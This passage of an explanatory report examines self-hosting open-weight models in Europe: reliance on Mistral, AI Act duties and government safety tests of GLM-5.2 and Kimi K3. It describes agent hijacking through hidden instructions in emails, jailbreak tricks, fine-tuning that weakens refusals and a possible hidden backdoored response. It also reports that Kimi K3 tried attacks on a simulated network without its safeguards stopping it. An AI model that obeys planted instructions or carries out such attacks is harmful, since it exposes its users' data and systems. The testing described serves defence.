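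The Microsoft agreement reduces wasted capacity, because Microsoft and Mistral's own customers will share the expanded infrastructure. Mistral therefore has a good economic reason for the agreement, even though it makes the company's political message harder to explain. Some spare capacity is also worth paying for, because a second data centre under different control can keep serving customers if the first one stops.

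### Depending on a European supplier

For now, Mistral is the only realistic supplier for a company that will accept only a European developer's frontier model. Mistral could use that position to raise prices or neglect smaller customers. It could also run short of money or sell itself to a foreign company. The French government can block some foreign takeovers of AI companies, but blocking a sale wouldn't make a struggling company profitable.

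Forkast argues that military and government contracts will make Mistral's position difficult to undo. The French state is becoming Mistral's customer, its political supporter and, through the public bank, its investor. This support may save Mistral in a crisis, which would reassure its customers. It could also make officials reluctant to choose a better rival, so Mistral would face less pressure to improve.

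There is little evidence of abuse by Mistral so far. Its list prices are still low, and it is trying to win customers from much larger companies. The risk of abuse would grow if procurement rules or long contracts shut out those competitors. Customers of Mistral's open models have the best protection, because they can change hosts. A company that pays for a custom model should ask for the same freedom in its contract, including a copy of the finished weights and the right to keep using them after the contract ends.

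## Who oversees a model that a company runs itself

A company that runs its own copy of a model takes over most of the safety work that a provider does for hosted customers. It has to notice misuse, keep records and repair faults itself. A dangerous model is also nearly impossible to withdraw, because its developer can't delete downloaded copies and no authority knows who has them.

### Five safety duties

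| Duty | Closed model on the provider's servers | Open-weight model on the company's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting misuse | The provider can check all customers' requests. | The company checks its own users. Nobody checks a criminal with a private copy. |
| Keeping logs | The provider, the customer or both, depending on the contract. | Only the company, if it sets up logging. |
| Correcting faults | The provider changes the model or its filters once for everyone. | The developer can publish a new version, but each company has to install it. |
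| Withdrawing the model | The provider can switch it off within hours. | The developer can stop further downloads from its own page. Existing copies keep working. |
| Reporting incidents | The provider may notice an incident itself. | The developer learns only what users tell it. |

A provider that hosts a model can compare activity across thousands of accounts. Anthropic gave this as a reason for keeping Fable 5's logs. If companies run a model themselves and each watches only its own users, nobody can make that comparison.

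For the machine builder, though, the most likely misuse comes from its own staff. Suppose an engineer who has just resigned asks the assistant for every drawing of the new spindle. A provider would see an authorised user asking ordinary technical questions, but the machine builder knows about the resignation and could spot the theft if someone reads the logs.

Criminals who download a model won't monitor their own use of it. The machine builder's decision to self-host hardly affects this risk, because the weights are public whether or not it uses them. The developer's decision to publish the weights matters much more. But companies that want to self-host give developers a commercial reason to publish, so they contribute to the risk indirectly.

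Faults in a model take longer to correct when a company runs it on its own servers. If a researcher discovers that a phrase in a document makes the model ignore its instructions, a provider might block the phrase for all its customers the same day. A company that runs the model itself would first have to learn of the problem, then write its own filter or download and test a new version. The advantage of running the model itself is that nobody else changes it without warning.

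Closed models that run on a customer's premises, such as Google's Gemini, fall in between. The supplier knows who its customers are and can require them by contract to update or delete the model.

### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates models and AI systems separately. DeepSeek's weights are a model, while the machine builder's assistant, with its search software and access rules, is a system. A provider develops or commissions a model or system and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system at work. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains the law as amended in July 2026.

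Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It must also write technical documentation for the authorities and give information about the model to companies that build systems on it. A provider is exempt from the last two duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and instructions for use. The exemption applies only if the provider doesn't make money from the model, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, so some open-weight models don't qualify.

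The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. It must also protect the model against cyberattacks, though guarding the weights from theft makes little sense once they are public. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine model providers that break the rules, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

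A common estimate of training compute is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D the number of training tokens. Mistral Large 4 uses 49 billion parameters per token, so it would pass 10²⁵ if Mistral trained it on more than about 34 trillion tokens. That is plausible for a model of its size, and a buyer shouldn't assume that Large 4 is exempt. The Commission has to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which the machine builder can check.

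If the machine builder makes its own assistant from downloaded weights, it is probably both the provider and the deployer of that system, because the act also covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. If the system isn't high-risk, the company has few duties. It must help its employees understand AI and, unless it's obvious, make sure they know they are dealing with an AI.

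The company has more duties if its personnel department uses the assistant to rank job applicants. Recruitment is on the act's list of high-risk uses, for which the main rules apply from 2 December 2027. The company would then have to assign competent people to oversee the assistant, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and stop using the assistant if it seemed dangerous. If the company puts the assistant into service before that date, these rules won't apply until it significantly changes the design.

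A company that builds a high-risk system also needs a written agreement with the model's developer covering technical information and help, even if the model is an open-source general-purpose model. DeepSeek seems unlikely to negotiate such an agreement with every company that downloads its weights.

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the EU's Machinery Regulation will govern a model that the machine builder uses to stop a spindle before it injures someone. The Omnibus requires the Commission to add AI safety requirements to that regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. They normally will not cover a model that only assists users or improves performance, unless its failure would endanger people or property.

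These rules leave a gap in incident reporting. Suppose the document assistant gives a fitter the wrong bearing preload, and the bearing fails and injures someone. The machine builder doesn't have to report this under the AI Act, because the assistant isn't high-risk. If the model poses systemic risk, its developer must track and report serious incidents, but it may never hear of this one. The employer may have to report the injury as a workplace accident, but the report might not name the model.

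For a high-risk system, the provider would have to report a serious incident within 15 days, or 10 if someone died. A deployer that discovers the incident must immediately tell the provider and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it has to take over the provider's reporting duties.

The AI Office supervises models and most systems made by the same company as the model they use. A national authority would supervise the machine builder's own assistant. If that authority were investigating a high-risk system and couldn't get information about the model, it could ask the AI Office, which would have to supply any relevant information within 30 days. If the company hadn't kept logs, neither the national authority nor the AI Office could recover them.

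### When fine-tuning makes a company a model provider

Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold for this is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original model, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

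Suppose the machine builder fine-tunes a model that uses 27 billion parameters for each token. Its archive contains 500 million tokens, and it trains on the whole archive three times:

6 × 27 billion × 1.5 billion = 2.4 × 10²⁰ calculations

If the original developer trained the model on 30 trillion tokens, the training took about 4.9 × 10²⁴ calculations. The threshold is a third of that, 1.6 × 10²⁴, which is roughly 6,700 times what the machine builder used. To cross it, the machine builder would have to train the model on 10 trillion tokens, or 20,000 times the size of its archive.

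If the company doesn't know how much compute the developer used and can't estimate it, the guidelines replace the original model's compute with a fixed number, which is 10²⁵ calculations for a model with systemic risk and 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. The lower of the two limits is therefore a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². The machine builder is still about 140 times below it.

A machine manufacturer will therefore almost never become a model provider by fine-tuning. If it did, and the original model had systemic risk, the manufacturer itself would have to meet the duties for such models. It would be ill-suited to that work, so a high threshold for becoming a provider makes sense.

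But compute is a poor measure of how much a modification affects safety. A small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, even if the training examples are harmless. The machine builder could make its model less safe while staying far below the limit, so it should repeat its safety tests after any fine-tuning. Its legal duties also depend far more on what it uses the assistant for than on the training. Ranking job applicants with an unmodified model brings many more duties than searching test reports with a heavily modified one.

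### What government tests found

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the weights of the Chinese model that Mistral now hosts and ran them on its own cloud servers without extra filters, as a company that hosts the model itself might. When it tested the American models' resistance to attack and misuse, it left their providers' usual filters on, so the comparison covers the whole service a customer gets.

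In one test, CAISI tried agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. For example, an attacker might use an invisible line in a supplier's email to instruct the machine builder's assistant to forward the builder's latest drawings. CAISI hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to try to get the model to carry out four malicious tasks. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, the model withstood more attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones.

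In CAISI's misuse tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when CAISI added known tricks for getting around refusals. But it refused none of ten longer tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack. Security researchers do the same work for defence, so a refusal isn't always desirable. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

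These tests measure only how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts. Anyone who runs the weights can also remove the safeguards, so the model is less resistant to a determined attacker than the test results suggest.

In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute joined CAISI to test another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. They asked it to exploit 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never gained full control of the target, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

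The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, so this result shows a danger to small, badly protected companies rather than to a well-guarded bank.

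Neither report includes a test of political bias. In a September 2025 evaluation, the same US agency found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. Running such a model in Germany doesn't remove this bias, because the bias is in the weights. It hardly affects a search for bearing grease, but it could distort a report on the risk of buying parts from Taiwan. The machine builder could check for it by asking several models the same 50 political questions in German, English and Chinese. The test should include a European model too, because Mistral ranked poorly at filtering Russian disinformation.

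CAISI isn't neutral, since its tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". But it found that GLM-5.2 resists hijacking fairly well, which suggests that it doesn't simply condemn Chinese models. European researchers can also repeat many of its tests because the weights are public.

### What local control gains and loses

Supporters of self-hosting point out that anyone able to withdraw dangerous models can also withdraw useful ones, as the June order against Anthropic showed. Similarly, a provider that reads prompts to catch criminals may also read a manufacturer's secrets.

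Local control also makes independent inspection easier. CAISI didn't need Z.ai's permission to test GLM-5.2, and the file it tested doesn't change, whereas a hosted provider can refuse access or alter its filters after a test. But researchers can't yet examine weights well enough to rule out a hidden response like the one in the fine-tuning experiment described earlier.

Critics argue that self-hosting spreads responsibility among companies that know much less about AI safety. A frontier developer has teams that study misuse full-time. A machine builder might have two engineers, who also have to keep the servers running, and a company with 50 employees may have nobody who reads the logs.

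EU lawmakers seem to accept that developers have less control over open releases. The 2026 amendment bans AI systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing sexual images of people without their consent. A provider that learns someone has got around its safeguards has to take corrective measures, but what counts as reasonable depends partly on how it released the system. For example, a provider that keeps control of its system by offering it through a website could track misuse. This approach is realistic, but it lets a developer reduce its legal obligations by giving up control.

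The importance of losing central control depends mainly on what the model can do. If a model that translates manuals has a fault, the machine builder can switch it off and get the translations another way. But one criminal with a copy of a model that can break into well-defended networks could do great damage, even if 10,000 companies used their copies responsibly.

Closed hosting may only delay that danger. GLM-5.2 roughly matched an American model released six months earlier, and CAISI (2026) put another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier. If the gap stays at six to eight months, open-weight models will match the best closed models of July 2026 in early 2027. The delay helps defenders only if they get access to the closed models and repair their systems in time.

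A company without much expertise could have a European host run the open-weight model. The host would see the company's prompts, but it could also install updates and watch for attacks across several customers. If a model proved dangerous, the host could switch it off for all of them. Giving up some secrecy for better oversight is reasonable for most of the machine builder's archive.

### Whether European hosting helps regulators

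The AI Act applies to any provider that supplies the EU market, wherever its servers are. Even if a general-purpose model runs outside the EU, the Commission can demand documents from its developer, test the model over the internet and call for its withdrawal. A developer outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative inside it, but the developer of an exempt open-source model does not.

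Location matters more when a company refuses to cooperate. Officials can inspect a data centre in Frankfurt, if necessary with a judge's permission, and a European company has property authorities can seize to collect a fine. If the Commission wanted GLM-5.2 off the market, Z.ai might ignore it, but Mistral, which hosts the model in Europe, would find it much harder to ignore an order from a European authority.

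Regulators therefore gain much more when a few European hosts serve many customers than when thousands of companies run the model in their own server rooms. A national authority can require a company to take a dangerous AI system out of use, but it has to find the company first. The EU's public database covers high-risk systems and some that fall just outside that category, so the machine builder's document assistant wouldn't be in it.

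European hosting also gives regulators little influence over training. A developer in California or Beijing decides how to train a model and whether to publish the weights, often before any European host is involved.

### Competing systems and international agreements

If each region wants its own models, an international safety agreement may need more signatories. Suppose five developers can train models that are dangerous if misused, and they agree not to publish the weights. A sixth developer that refuses to join could defeat the purpose of the agreement by publishing its own model's weights. Governments that pay for a national model may also hesitate to delay it or to let foreign inspectors see how it works.

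Demand for local hosting complicates oversight less than demand for local models does. A dozen European hosts can run the same few models, so an agreement about training would still involve only a few developers. But an agreement about use would be harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to check every host and every company that runs its own copy.

Countries with competing AI industries can still cooperate. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together, although neither government controls its developer, Moonshot. Open weights make this easier, since any government can test a published model without asking a rival for access. A European developer might also give the EU more expertise and a stronger position in negotiations, but it would probably lobby against limits that hurt its business, as companies elsewhere do.

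CAISI is under instructions to resist foreign regulation of American technology, which suggests that rivalry already hinders cooperation. The US government can share test results with Europe while opposing the rules that Europe wants to base on them. Governments can therefore agree more easily on how to measure a danger than on who must stop selling a model.

### Logs, incident reports and earlier tests

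Audit logs kept by the customer could restore some oversight without requiring it to send prompts to a provider. The machine builder would keep its logs on its own server, and each night its software would send an outside auditor a digital fingerprint of that day's file. If someone later changed even one word, the fingerprint would no longer match. After an incident, the auditor could visit the company, read the relevant log and check whether anyone had altered it.

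The fingerprint can't show that the company logged everything. The logs also contain the secrets that self-hosting was meant to protect, and they record what employees do, so a German works council would want a say in how the company uses them. A company could keep full logs only for agents that can send emails or change files, and simpler records for document searches. These measures wouldn't help against criminals, because they won't keep logs for an auditor.

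Shared incident reports would help reveal ordinary faults. One company might dismiss a wrong preload as a curiosity, but reports from ten companies about the same model version would point to a defect. A report could give the model's fingerprint, its settings and a short description of the harm, without any drawings. The AI Office could collect such reports, because national authorities already have to notify the Commission of serious incidents with high-risk systems.

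Companies may not want to admit mistakes, so a voluntary scheme would probably need to keep their names confidential. The EU could also require reports of deaths and serious injuries involving any AI system used at work. That would close the gap in the preload example and add little burden, since such accidents should be rare. Developers could then warn companies that had registered their copies.

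A government institute can test the general model before deployment, as CAISI does. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, also reports an agreement to support AI evaluation when the US government buys AI. The machine builder still has to test its own installation before using it, because CAISI tested GLM-5.2 at one byte per parameter, and a version at half a byte or with fine-tuning may behave differently. The company could plant hidden instructions in 100 harmless documents and check whether its assistant obeys any of them. It should also prevent the assistant from sending files outside the company, so that a successful attack does less damage.

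Testing an open-weight model is most useful before the developer publishes the weights. The test results for Kimi K3 appeared on 23 July 2026, four days before the latest planned date for publishing its weights. Moonshot had offered the model as a hosted service since 16 July, so the hosted period before publication was due to last at most 11 days. A developer could instead host a new model for three months, watch how people misuse it and let outside institutes test it before deciding whether to publish the weights. Companies that want to self-host would have to wait, but a three-month delay matters little for an assistant that searches old test reports.
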